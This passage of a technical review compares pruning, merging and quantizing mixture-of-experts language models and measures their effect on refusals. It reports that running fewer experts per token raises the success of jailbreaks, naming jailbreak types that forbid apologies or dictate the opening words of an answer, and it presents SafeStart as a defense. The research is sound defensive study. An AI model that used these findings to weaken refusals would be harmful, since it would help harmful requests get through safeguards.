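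The other models' refusal rates changed less. Llama refused about 89% of unsafe prompts and 16% of harmless ones after a million tokens in equal shares, and about 65% and 9% after the planned mix. SmolLM2 refused 75% and 21% with equal shares, and 43% and 8% with a variant of the planned mix. OLMo's rates were similar under every mix. The mixes differed in more than their share of safety data, and the planned Llama runs also trained different weights, so the safety data may not explain the whole change. Each rate is also based on only 100 prompts, none of them a jailbreak.

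Over-refusal may be avoidable. The safety pool combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions, such as a request to summarise a text, and a student can tell those apart by alarming words alone. Adding harmless prompts that contain such words, paired with helpful answers, would force it to use other cues. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's refusal training included such prompts, and over-refusal hardly changed. For a student of Qwen, the answers would have to come from a source other than Qwen.

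## Removing experts or averaging them in mixture-of-experts models

Nvidia removed half of Llama's layers, then used 94 billion tokens of distillation to restore the model. Some mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, can lose half their experts and keep nearly all of their coding ability without retraining, because each token uses only a few experts. A developer can delete experts or average them into the ones that remain. Both methods can produce a model of the same size that does the same amount of computation per token, so this is the most direct comparison between pruning and merging.

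### The router, the experts and the memory they take up

In a mixture-of-experts model, most blocks have many small feed-forward networks, the experts, in place of a single large one. For each token, a router scores all the experts and picks the few with the highest scores. It turns those scores into gates, positive numbers that usually add up to 1. If gᵢ is the gate of expert i and fᵢ is its output, the layer produces the sum over the chosen experts:

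h = Σᵢ gᵢfᵢ

With two chosen experts whose gates are 0.7 and 0.3 and whose outputs are (1, 2) and (3, 0), the result is

(0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3, 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0) = (1.6, 1.4)

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 mixture-of-experts layers with 128 experts each, and its router picks eight per layer for each token, so a token uses only about 3 billion of the 30.5 billion weights. But all 128 experts in each layer have to stay in memory, because the next token may need a different eight. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 61 gigabytes, though it does about as much arithmetic per token as a model a tenth its size.

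Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, found that removing half the experts cut the memory needed to load this model by 47%. The amount of computation per token stays the same, since the router still picks eight experts for each one. Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found that pruning left speed at 0.94 to 1.03 times the original when handling one request at a time. A service that handles many requests at once may gain more, because the freed memory can hold more key-value caches.

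### How merging took an early lead

*Merge, Then Compress* (2023) introduced a merging method called M-SMoE. It finds the experts that the router uses most, groups the others around them and averages each group, giving more weight to the experts with more use. If one expert handled 300 tokens of the calibration data and another handled 100, and the same weight is 0.6 in the first and 0.2 in the second, the merged weight is

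(300 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2) / 400 = 0.5

*Retraining-Free Merging of Sparse MoE via Hierarchical Clustering* (2024) presents HC-SMoE, a method that computes each expert's average output over the calibration data, then repeatedly joins the groups of experts with the closest outputs until the target number of groups remains.

Both methods beat the pruning methods of their time on multiple-choice tests. These tests usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, so the model doesn't write anything. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks that require writing, such as programming, and pruning did better. Most of them work at Cerebras, which makes AI chips.

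They also measured the distance between experts to explain why averaging them is hard. Merging depends on closeness, and the experts that M-SMoE and HC-SMoE group together are much further apart than a model and its fine-tuned version. The experts remain far apart even after M-SMoE reorders the units inside each one to align them.

### The error from a fixed average

Lasby and colleagues argue that merging also takes away some of the router's control. Consider two experts, i and j, that both process a token. Write r for the mixing ratio, the first expert's share of their combined gate:

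r = gᵢ / (gᵢ + gⱼ)

Their joint contribution to the layer's output is then

gᵢfᵢ + gⱼfⱼ = (gᵢ + gⱼ) × (r fᵢ + (1 − r) fⱼ)

The router chooses r anew for each token. M-SMoE and HC-SMoE replace the pair with one expert and give it the sum of the two gates. If the merged expert's output is a fixed average of the two, with a share α for the first, the pair's contribution becomes

(gᵢ + gⱼ) × (α fᵢ + (1 − α) fⱼ)

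Subtracting one from the other leaves an error of (gᵢ + gⱼ) × (r − α) × (fᵢ − fⱼ). To get the average squared error, Lasby and colleagues assume that the three factors vary more or less independently. The best α is then the average of r, and the error that remains is

error ≈ E[(gᵢ + gⱼ)²] × Var[r] × G

where E means the average over tokens, Var[r] is the variance of the mixing ratio and G is the average squared distance between the two experts' outputs.

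Suppose the gates always add up to 0.4, r is 0.9 for half the tokens and 0.1 for the other half, and G is 1. The average of r is 0.5, and its variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The error is

0.4² × 0.16 × 1 = 0.0256

No other fixed average gives a lower overall error. Setting α to 0.7 lowers the error on tokens with r = 0.9 but raises the overall error to 0.032. Merging would cause no error if r were 0.5 for every token or if the two experts gave identical outputs.

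The formula leaves out an error that merging introduces. Merging averages the experts' weights, which would be the same as averaging their outputs only if the experts were linear. They are nonlinear, so a merged expert can produce outputs unlike those of either original expert.

### The error from removing an expert

Deleting expert j changes nothing for tokens that never used it. For the others, the router promotes the next expert in line, m, and rescales the gates. In the simplest case expert m takes over exactly the gate that j had, and the squared error is

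gⱼ² × ‖fⱼ − fₘ‖²

In general, Lasby and colleagues show that the swap changes the output by at most gⱼ × (‖fⱼ‖ + ‖fₘ‖), where the bars denote an output's size. Rescaling the other gates adds another error, which is usually smaller. The mixing ratio doesn't appear in these formulas because the router still controls every remaining expert separately.

The example above shows why this doesn't make pruning better for every model. The gate of expert j is 0.36 for half the tokens and 0.04 for the rest. If its replacement takes over the same gate and the squared distance between their outputs is 1, deleting j causes an average error of

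(0.36² + 0.04²) / 2 = 0.0656

which is more than twice the error from merging. But if the layer contains another expert whose gate never exceeds 0.04, deleting that one costs at most 0.0016 under the same assumption. Pruning works well when some experts contribute little, and merging works well when some are nearly interchangeable. Lasby and colleagues say themselves that neither method is clearly superior in all cases. They expect pruning to win in models with many small experts, where each gate is small and the mixing ratios vary widely.

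Their own method, REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning), looks for experts that contribute little. It scores each expert by

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ × ‖fⱼ‖ over the tokens that use expert j

and removes the experts with the lowest scores. Suppose one expert handles 10,000 tokens with a gate of 0.05 and outputs of size 2, while another handles only 100 tokens with a gate of 0.3 and outputs of the same size. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.6. A method that counts usage would delete the second expert, but REAP keeps it because it contributes a lot when the router does call on it.

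### Half the experts removed

The table shows Lasby and colleagues' results after halving the number of experts without retraining. The second model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 107 billion weights. All methods used calibration data that matched the type of task.

| Version | Coding | Creative writing | Maths | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 55.8 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| Merged, M-SMoE | 39.7 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 45.1 |
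| Merged, HC-SMoE | 36.4 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 54.2 |
| Pruned by usage | 45.2 | 67.7 | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| Pruned, REAP | 54.1 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, original | 58.0 | 83.9 | 88.2 | 74.7 |
| Merged, M-SMoE | 28.4 | 39.1 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| Merged, HC-SMoE | 41.9 | 59.3 | 70.0 | 56.4 |
| Pruned by usage | 30.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Pruned, REAP | 51.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 | 55.4 |

HC-SMoE had the best multiple-choice score on both models, so the earlier findings hold up. But on Qwen it lost a third of the coding score and almost all of the creative writing score. The merged models' text was more repetitive, and their predictions drifted from the original model's faster as an answer got longer. Multiple-choice tests don't measure these problems because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

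Pruning had a much smaller advantage when a quarter of the experts were removed. At that level, M-SMoE scored 53.7 on coding and 88.6 on maths with Qwen, while REAP scored 55.1 and 88.8. M-SMoE also did better at coding on models with a few large experts, which is consistent with the analysis.

Lasby and colleagues compared only pruning methods on two much larger models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Removing half the experts lowered Qwen3-Coder-480B's coding score from 63.6 to 61.9 and Kimi-K2's from 63.1 to 62.4. Kimi-K2 also fixed as many real software bugs as before. They call this near-lossless, which is fair for code, but Kimi-K2's multiple-choice average fell from 78.0 to 64.3, and its score on conversations that need several rounds of tool use fell from 35.5 to 16.4.

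Pruning is also easier than merging to apply to a model that is already quantized, as Kimi-K2 was. The developer can copy the remaining experts' stored weights unchanged, whereas merging produces new weights that often need quantizing again.

### What the calibration data protects

REAP's coding results depend on calibrating on code. After calibration on web text from C4, some of the compressed models could no longer write coherent programs.

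Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B with a quarter of the experts removed. EvalPlus is a programming test, and the last two columns use C4.

| Rule for choosing experts | EvalPlus, code calibration | EvalPlus, C4 calibration | Multiple choice, C4 calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.1 | 87.1 | 73.7 |
| Usage | 86.2 | 0.0 | 73.2 |
| REAP | 85.2 | 59.9 | 72.1 |
| REAP without the gates | 87.1 | 86.8 | 72.7 |

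When usage was measured on web text, pruning the least-used experts eliminated the model's programming ability, while its multiple-choice average fell by half a point. The router rarely sends web text to the experts it uses for code, so this method removes them. It could also remove an expert that matters mainly for refusing harmful requests, though these comparisons didn't test refusals.

Liu and colleagues propose the rule in the last row. It averages the size of an expert's output and ignores its gate. It worked best when the calibration data didn't match the task. With matching data, all the rules they tried scored between 85 and 87, so a developer who knows how the model will be used gains more from choosing suitable calibration text than from choosing a rule.

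### REAM, a merging method without summed gates

*REAM* (Jha, Hashemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), from Samsung and research institutes in Montreal, responded with a merging method that avoids the error in REAP's formula. It ranks experts by REAP's score and keeps the top ones as centres. Starting with the highest-ranked centre, it groups each centre with up to 16 of the most similar leftover experts and averages each group, with weights based on the experts' scores. It then deletes the leftover experts' entries in the router, as pruning does, so it never adds gates together.

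In practice this is very close to pruning. Reducing 128 experts to 96 leaves 32 to merge, and two centres have room for all of them. If the grouping works as described, 94 of the 96 remaining experts are the same as those REAP would keep, but the two that change are the highest-ranked in the layer.

With a quarter of its experts removed, a newer version of Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 69.8 with REAM, 68.6 with REAP and 67.4 with HC-SMoE on six tests that require written answers. The original model averaged 70.9. REAM's lead over REAP is weak evidence that it is the better method, because Jha and colleagues tried ten mixtures of calibration text and reported each method's best result. The lead also depends on AIME25, a test with only 30 maths problems, of which the REAM model solved three more than the REAP model. Without that test, REAP would lead by about half a point.

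The results on three larger models are more convincing, because Jha and colleagues used the same calibration mixture throughout. REAM led by about two points on each model, or by roughly one point without AIME25. However, REAM recalculated its statistics after compressing each layer, while REAP used statistics from the intact model. In a separate experiment, dropping this step lowered REAM's score on the written tests by 1.2 points, so it could account for most of the remaining lead. With half the experts removed from the smaller model, REAP scored higher on written answers, 62.8 to 60.7.

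### Two comparisons by other researchers

In August 2026, Benazir and colleagues compared REAP and REAM on Qwen3-30B-A3B with a quarter of the experts removed. On an average of seven tests, with the original model's score set at 100, REAP lost 5.31 points and REAM lost 6.05. The difference between them came entirely from the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, where the original model scored 93.9, REAP 81.1 and REAM 73.2. REAM was slightly ahead on the average of the other six tests, so the result is close to a tie.

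Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) found a larger difference in November, in *Prune, Don't Merge*, when they tested both methods on work from Hostinger, the web-hosting company that employs them. They used 2,000 real requests for each of five tasks, in 17 to 35 languages depending on the task. Three tasks need only a short label or name. The other two require a one- or two-sentence description of a web domain and a complete marketing email in HTML. The table gives the original Qwen3-30B-A3B's score and the change in points after compression.

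| Task | Original | REAP, 25% removed | REAM, 25% removed | REAP, 50% removed | REAM, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting mentions of colours or fonts | 98.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Finding a brand name | 64.8 | +3.9 | −0.3 | +4.2 | +5.9 |
| Categorising products | 81.7 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −6.7 | −10.4 |
| Domain descriptions | 93.5 | −13.0 | −31.1 | −22.2 | −30.1 |
| Marketing emails | 70.2 | +0.9 | −29.3 | −25.0 | −45.1 |

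With a quarter of the experts removed, REAP lost almost nothing on the three short tasks and on emails, but its domain descriptions got worse. With half removed, it lost 22 to 25 points on the two writing tasks. REAP did significantly better than REAM in 16 of 20 comparisons across two models, and REAM did better in two, both on brand names. On Qwen, REAM did better because it offered a brand name more often, which helps when every test request contains one.

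Most of the failures affected the form of the answers. Emails that passed the basic checks scored 79.2 on average with the original Qwen and 76.5 after REAP removed half the experts. But the share that passed fell from 89% to 59%, mainly because layouts no longer fitted a phone screen or the model never finished. For the domain descriptions, the prompt asked for an opening like "This domain is" in the customer's language, but the compressed models often copied the English words and then switched language. REAM at 25% did this in 40% of the non-English answers, compared with 3% for the original.

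Answers that never finish also raise the running cost. The original Qwen ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens on six of the 2,000 emails, REAP at 50% on 102, and REAM at 50% on 215. In total, REAM generated almost twice as many tokens as the original, so a developer who compresses the model to save memory could end up paying for almost twice the computation.

The second model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, was more fragile. Removing a quarter of its experts with REAP lowered its scores by three to six points on three of the five tasks. Little can be learned from its email results, since the original model scored only 12.8.

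It is not clear why REAM fell so far behind here after near ties elsewhere. Its averaging changes the highest-ranked experts, and tasks with strict formats may expose small errors that don't lower benchmark scores. The calibration data may also have contributed, since it came from Hostinger's own requests and only 8.7% of its tokens belonged to answers. Rasymas and Kvedaras also had to adapt REAM's code to their own software, with four known differences from the original, and they compressed each model only once per setting. Someone would need to run the published REAM models on similar tasks to rule out a problem with the adaptation.

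### Quantization saves more memory for less damage

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, von Rad and colleagues found that quantization with GPTQ raised perplexity more than pruning with Wanda did. Benazir and colleagues got the opposite ranking with a different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M. It raised perplexity only from 7.36 to 7.41, whereas removing experts with REAP raised it to 9.46.

| Version of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Size | Average of seven tests |
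|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1 GB | 81.4 |
| Pruned with REAP | 44.0 GB | 77.1 |
| Stored in 4 bits | 18.6 GB | 81.3 |
| Pruned and stored in 4 bits | 13.4 GB | 76.2 |

The paper gives the share of experts removed as 19% in one place and 25% in another. Storing the model in 4 bits saved more than twice as much memory as pruning, with almost no loss of quality, and made the model roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Removing experts makes sense mainly when the 4-bit model still doesn't fit in memory. In this case it saves another five gigabytes but lowers the score by five points.

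Pruning harms some models much more than others. The same pipeline lowered the average score of the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by less than one point. Perplexity rose by about half in the 235-billion-weight Qwen3, so pruning doesn't necessarily harm a larger model less.

### Learning when to prune and when to merge

Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026), in *DPMA*, let a short training run choose between pruning and merging for each expert. The method also has a third option, absorption, which deletes an expert's weights but keeps its entry in the router. When the router picks the deleted expert, another expert does the work and receives a share of its gate. For a deleted expert e and a remaining expert r, the new gate and weights are

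new gate = gᵣ + α gₑ

new weights = θᵣ + β (θₑ − θᵣ)

When α and β are both zero, the method is plain pruning. With β = 0.25, a weight of 0.8 in the remaining expert and the matching weight of 0.4 in the deleted one combine into 0.7. With α = 0.5, a deleted expert's gate of 0.2 adds 0.1 to its replacement's gate. Training adjusts α and β so that the compressed model's predictions match the original's on calibration text, while the original weights stay fixed. It also sets how many experts to keep in each layer, whereas REAP and REAM keep the same number in every layer.

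The table shows average scores over eight multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would score about 34. The DPMA scores are for the variant that may run more experts per token than the original model. A variant without the extra computation scored up to 1.5 points lower on these two models.

| Model and method | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (original 72.0), REAP | 71.0 | 61.4 | 42.8 |
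| HC-SMoE | 63.8 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| DPMA | 71.3 | 65.8 | 51.5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (original 65.3), REAP | 58.8 | 44.7 | 33.7 |
| HC-SMoE | 58.0 | 45.1 | 36.4 |
| DPMA | 57.9 | 46.9 | 39.5 |

The best mix of operations depended on the model. At 50% compression, DPMA pruned 85.9% of the experts it removed from Qwen. In OLMoE, a much smaller open model, it pruned only 8.4% and used absorption for most of the rest. This suggests that neither pruning nor merging is best for every model. Merging alone added little to pruning. On OLMoE, Irureta and colleagues got an average score of 45.7 across all compression levels with only pruning. Adding merging gave 45.5 without extra computation, and allowing all three operations gave 47.4.

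DPMA's lead may not hold for written answers. Irureta and colleagues calibrated on C4 and tested only multiple choice. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, that same combination hid a complete loss of programming ability.

### Keeping only a quarter of the experts

Anik Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, used REAP to cut Ornith-1.5-122B, an open reasoning model, from 256 experts per layer to 64. The pruned model, stored at about 2 bits per weight, takes up 11.6 gibibytes. It solved 71 of 120 programming problems that required long answers, compared with 107 for the unpruned model in the same 2-bit format. On 44 problems, the pruned model repeated the same text until it hit the token limit. The unpruned model never did this, so pruning caused the loops, not quantization.

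Anik Jha recovered some of the loss without further training by making repeated tokens less likely, stopping any answer that began to loop and letting the model try again up to three times. With these changes, the pruned model solved 104 of 130 new problems. Restoring two experts per layer and training small LoRA-style corrections for the others raised this to 116, but the run took 1.7 times as long.

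The same repair led to a larger increase in solved problems on Laguna-S-2.1, a model from Poolside, but the repaired model still solved far fewer than the unpruned one. With a quarter of its experts and the same retries, the model solved 36 of the 130 problems. The restored experts and corrections raised this to 57, compared with 119 for the unpruned model.

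## What running with fewer experts does to refusals

A developer can speed up a mixture-of-experts model by having the router pick fewer experts for each token, without deleting anything from the model. In vLLM, a common program for serving models, this takes a one-line configuration change. In some models, the change also makes a jailbreak more likely to succeed, while barely affecting scores on ordinary tests.

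### All the experts stay in memory

Deleting experts saves memory, while running fewer of them saves computation. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) give the example of Qwen3.5-122B, which takes up about 240 gigabytes. Deleting half its experts would reduce that to 125 gigabytes without lowering the computation per token. Running half as many experts for each token would roughly halve the experts' arithmetic but leave all 240 gigabytes in memory.

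Most of the speed-up comes from reading fewer weights from memory, so it depends on how many different experts the concurrent requests use in total. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, counted these in Qwen1.5-MoE, an early Alibaba model with 60 experts per layer, of which the router normally picks four per token. With eight requests running together, cutting that to three reduced the average number of different experts each layer read per step from 22.1 to 17.8, and generation became 16% faster. With 128 requests, the average fell only from 59.1 to 58.5, because that many tokens use nearly every expert anyway, and generation became 1% faster. A single request gained 7%, because the experts account for a smaller share of each step when it runs alone.

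### Two thirds of the usual number

Potraghloo and colleagues tested nine models, mainly running each with two thirds of its usual number of experts, rounded up. An earlier study of twelve models had recommended this setting because it kept 98.8% of the models' accuracy on average.

The harmful prompts were 472 requests from two public collections, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The researchers gave the models each request on its own and inside two jailbreaks, one that forbids apologies and disclaimers and one that dictates the opening words of the answer. Llama Guard 3, an automatic classifier, labeled each answer as harmful or not. In this table, "jailbreak" means the one that forbids apologies, and the last column gives the gain in generation speed with eight requests at once.

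| Model | Experts per token | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, jailbreak | MMLU | GSM8K | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 7.6% → 7.6% | 46.6% → 65.0% | 58.2 → 57.6 | 58.7 → 56.3 | +16% |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 3.4% → 2.8% | 24.2% → 33.7% | 51.9 → 51.3 | 70.8 → 68.2 | +17% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 12.3% → 15.7% | 43.6% → 50.2% | 52.8 → 50.9 | 68.5 → 67.0 | +25% |
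| Qwen2-57B | 8 → 6 | 3.6% → 4.0% | 45.3% → 47.7% | 73.1 → 72.9 | 85.8 → 86.5 | – |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | 8.7% → 9.5% | 41.7% → 42.6% | 69.9 → 68.3 | 91.1 → 88.5 | +26% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 6 → 4 | 18.9% → 18.9% | 37.5% → 36.9% | 45.2 → 43.9 | 54.1 → 50.6 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | 1.7% → 1.1% | 6.6% → 5.9% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | 1.3% → 1.3% | 10.0% → 5.7% | 79.7 → 77.9 | 92.7 → 92.0 | +15% |
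| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | 37.3% → 32.4% | 86.9% → 81.6% | 66.9 → 66.1 | 85.9 → 83.2 | +21% |

Under this jailbreak, only the first three models got worse by more than chance would explain, and the last two got safer. Plain requests would have revealed little. The other jailbreak affected a different set of models, raising the rate of harmful answers from 58.5% to 65.3% in Ling-lite, which had looked stable. A role-play jailbreak nearly doubled the rate in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 13.6% to 26.7%. A developer who tests only one jailbreak can therefore miss the problem.

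The classifier overstates some of these changes because it counts most vague or partial answers as harmful. Two people labelled 587 answers without knowing which version had written them. When they counted only clearly harmful answers, the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE was 13.6 points, compared with 18.4 using the classifier. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the rise was 2.5 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 6.6 using the classifier.

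Running with even fewer experts weakened refusals further. With four of its eight experts, OLMoE gave harmful answers to 60.2% of the jailbroken requests, two and a half times its original rate, while its MMLU score fell by less than four points.

Over-refusal rates did not signal a problem either. Potraghloo and colleagues measured them with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless requests with alarming words. Qwen1.5-MoE refused 24.0% of the harmless requests before the change and 18.8% after, which looks like an improvement. In the other models tested, the rate changed by at most 2.4 percentage points.

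### The experts' total weight

The models differ in how they use the experts' gates when fewer experts run. Suppose four experts have gates of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 0.75. Dropping the last expert leaves 0.65. Some models rescale the gates to always add up to 1, so the remaining experts make up for the missing one. Others use the gates as they are, so the experts' total weight falls by 13% relative to the rest of the model.

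Under the jailbreak that forbids apologies, all five models that don't rescale gave harmful answers significantly more often for at least one number of experts. Of the four that do rescale, only Qwen3 got worse, and only with two of its eight experts, when it could no longer do arithmetic. Ling-lite's rate of harmful answers rose by 0.8 points with rescaling and by 5.7 points with rescaling switched off.

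Potraghloo and colleagues also separated the lost weight from the lost experts:

| Change in harmful answers, in points | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer experts | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| All experts, with gates lowered to the same total | +4.0 | +8.1 | +4.2 |
| Fewer experts, with the original total restored | +12.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |

Restoring the total weight would have been enough to undo the harm in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE under this jailbreak, but with the weight restored, DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 4.2 percentage points more of the harmful requests made without a jailbreak. In Qwen1.5-MoE, most of the harm came from the missing expert.

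### All experts for the prompt and eight tokens

The first few words of an answer mostly determine whether a model refuses. Of the 101 answers that became harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 already differed from the original answer at the first token. Using fewer experts only for the prompt and that first token, then letting the intact model continue, still produced 91% of the increase in harmful answers in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE.

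Their remedy, SafeStart, therefore runs the usual number of experts at the start of each response and fewer afterwards. It is a vLLM patch of about 160 lines. vLLM numbers a request's tokens from zero, so a prompt of 100 tokens occupies positions 0 to 99. Processing position 99 produces the first token of the answer, and position 106 produces the eighth. The patch marks every position from 107 on. At each layer, the router picks its usual experts for all tokens. For marked tokens, the patch then replaces the lowest-ranked choices with a dummy expert whose gate is zero, which the chip skips without loading any weights. Because the rule depends only on position, it still works if the server interrupts a request and recomputes part of it.

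Each cell in this table gives the result with fewer experts throughout, followed by the result with SafeStart. The researchers did not use the 889 new requests to design the method, and they decided how to analyze the results before generating any answers to those requests.

| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in harmful answers, 472 requests | +18.4 → −0.6 | +6.6 → +0.6 | +9.5 → +1.3 |
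| Change in harmful answers, 889 new requests | +21.4 → +0.6 | +5.8 → +2.6 | +10.3 → +0.8 |
| Gain in speed, eight requests at once | 15.8% → 15.9% | 27.4% → 23.4% | 16.0% → 15.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 18.8% → 24.0% | 10.8% → 10.0% | 9.6% → 8.8% |
| GSM8K | 56.3 → 57.9 | 67.0 → 67.1 | 68.2 → 71.6 |

On the new requests, SafeStart undid nearly all of the damage in two models but only 56% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It restores the original model's behaviour, including its faults. Qwen1.5-MoE again refuses 24% of harmless prompts, and under the jailbreak it still answers nearly half of the harmful ones.

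The speed figures come from favourable conditions, with 256-token answers and a fixed group of requests. When requests arrived at random, at one to four per second, Qwen1.5-MoE kept only 60 to 65% of the speed gain. Running fewer experts also shortens the wait for the first token by 3 to 6%, but SafeStart loses that saving. SafeStart saves the least computation on long prompts with short answers, because the whole prompt runs with the usual number of experts. In one test with another method of skipping experts, adding SafeStart cut the share of skipped expert computations from 23.5% to 10.1%.

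A developer can recover speed by using even fewer experts after the eighth token. With half the usual number, the three models generated text 38 to 44% faster than the originals, and the rate of harmful answers rose by at most 0.6 points on the first set of requests. GSM8K scores were three to five points lower than the originals'.

SafeStart works less well when a jailbreak delays the model's decision whether to refuse past the eighth token. Under the jailbreak that dictates the opening words, Ling-lite's rate of harmful answers rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and 6.8 points without it. Protecting the first 32 tokens instead of the first eight reduced the rise to 1.5 points. Potraghloo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat SafeStart, which handles only single-turn conversations.

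Another option is to drop an expert only when its gate is small compared with the largest one. This rule was slower than always dropping the same number of experts, but at about the same average number of experts, it caused no significant rise in harmful answers in the three affected models, even without SafeStart. However, when the rule left OLMoE with an average of 4.8 experts per token, harmful answers rose by 15 points.

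### Specific to refusals, or general damage?

The models' GSM8K scores fell by up to 3.5 points, so the extra harmful answers might be a symptom of a slightly worse model. The best evidence against this is a 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE, which lost more accuracy than the version with three experts. It scored 56.7 on MMLU and 55.7 on GSM8K, yet its harmful answers under the jailbreak fell by 8.5 points. Qwen3 and Moonlight also lost accuracy and became safer.

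Potraghloo and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models. They averaged the internal values at the last token of the prompt, separately for 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages is a direction that separates requests the model tends to refuse from those it answers. Running fewer experts moved the values for harmful requests towards the harmless side. Moving them back along this direction alone removed 97% of the increase that came through the first token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. Corrections along random directions left the increase in place.

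Running fewer experts causes damage by weakening refusals, but this looks more like a general disturbance that tips borderline decisions than the loss of experts devoted to refusing. It shifted nearly every refusal by a similar small amount, and the refusals that failed were mostly those the model had been least sure of. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 70% of the least confident third turned into harmful answers, compared with 13% of the most confident third. Replacing the last chosen expert with the next in line, without lowering the number of experts or their total weight, also raised harmful answers in the three affected models, by 5 to 12 points.

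A better control would compare refusals with harmless decisions that are equally close, such as yes-or-no questions on which the model's first token is just as uncertain. If running fewer experts changed those answers as often as it changed refusals, refusals would not be especially fragile. The 4-bit comparison also needs repeating on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with several kinds of damage that lower ordinary scores by the same amount.

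### Refusals after deleting or merging experts

Much less evidence exists on refusals in models that have permanently lost experts. Potraghloo and colleagues deleted a quarter of the experts with REAP, but GSM8K scores fell by 30 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 52 in OLMoE. Such large losses suggested a problem with their setup, so they left REAP out of the safety comparison. Tseng and colleagues deleted up to half the experts in three larger models and tested them on mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, but not refusals.

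Potraghloo and colleagues cite one study for the claim that permanent compression harms safety. In *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (2026), Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues compressed Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B while varying the proportion of safety data. The results of deleting or merging experts depended heavily on that proportion. Merging with HC-SMoE was the least stable method overall. Quantization was generally steadier, though it also changed behaviour.

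Merging therefore came out worse than pruning, as Rasymas and Kvedaras also found on ordinary tasks. But instability across fairness, bias and safety tests can mean that results get better or worse, so this ranking doesn't establish that merging removes more refusals than pruning.

Some apparent improvements were also misleading. Certain heavily pruned models looked less erratic on fairness tests, but when Szentmiklossy and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts, those models' answers differed more from the original model's.

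The sensitivity to safety data would make sense if refusals depend heavily on a few experts. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes training that spreads safety behaviour over more experts. That might also help a model keep its refusals when a developer removes some experts.

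## Merging a long-reasoning model with a short-answering one

Running fewer experts lowers the cost of each token, but a developer can also save money by getting the model to write fewer tokens. Reasoning models often write far more than a problem needs before they answer. Merging one with a closely related model that answers briefly can shorten its output. The merged model is about as large as either original, so the saving comes from writing fewer tokens.

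*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 survey, describes an early example, Moonshot's Kimi k1.5. The company averaged a long-reasoning model with a short-reasoning one and lost little accuracy.

### What shorter answers save

The price of an answer depends on two lengths:

cost = prompt tokens × input price + answer tokens × output price

In *QA-Merging*, Zhong, Qu and colleagues (2026) merged two models of 1.5 billion weights and cut the average answer from 8,162 tokens to 2,404. At an illustrative price of $1 per million answer tokens, a million answers would cost $2,404 instead of $8,162, a saving of 70.5%. Merging doesn't change the cost of the prompts, so a service that reads long documents and writes short replies saves a smaller share of its bill.

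The saving also depends on the questions. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the average answer shrank by only 26%, from 978 tokens to 722. On AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, it shrank by 77%. The overall average weights each test equally, so those 30 problems count as much as GSM8K's 1,319.

### One fraction for every layer

The usual recipe starts from the short-answering model and adds part of the reasoning model's task vector. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, write it separately for each layer l:

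θₗ(merged) = θₗ(short) + λₗ × (θₗ(reasoning) − θₗ(short))

The fraction λₗ is the share of the reasoning model's change that the layer keeps.

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, merged two pairs of models, using the same fraction in every layer. One pair is the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B. The other is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests and answer length as a percentage of the reasoning model's.

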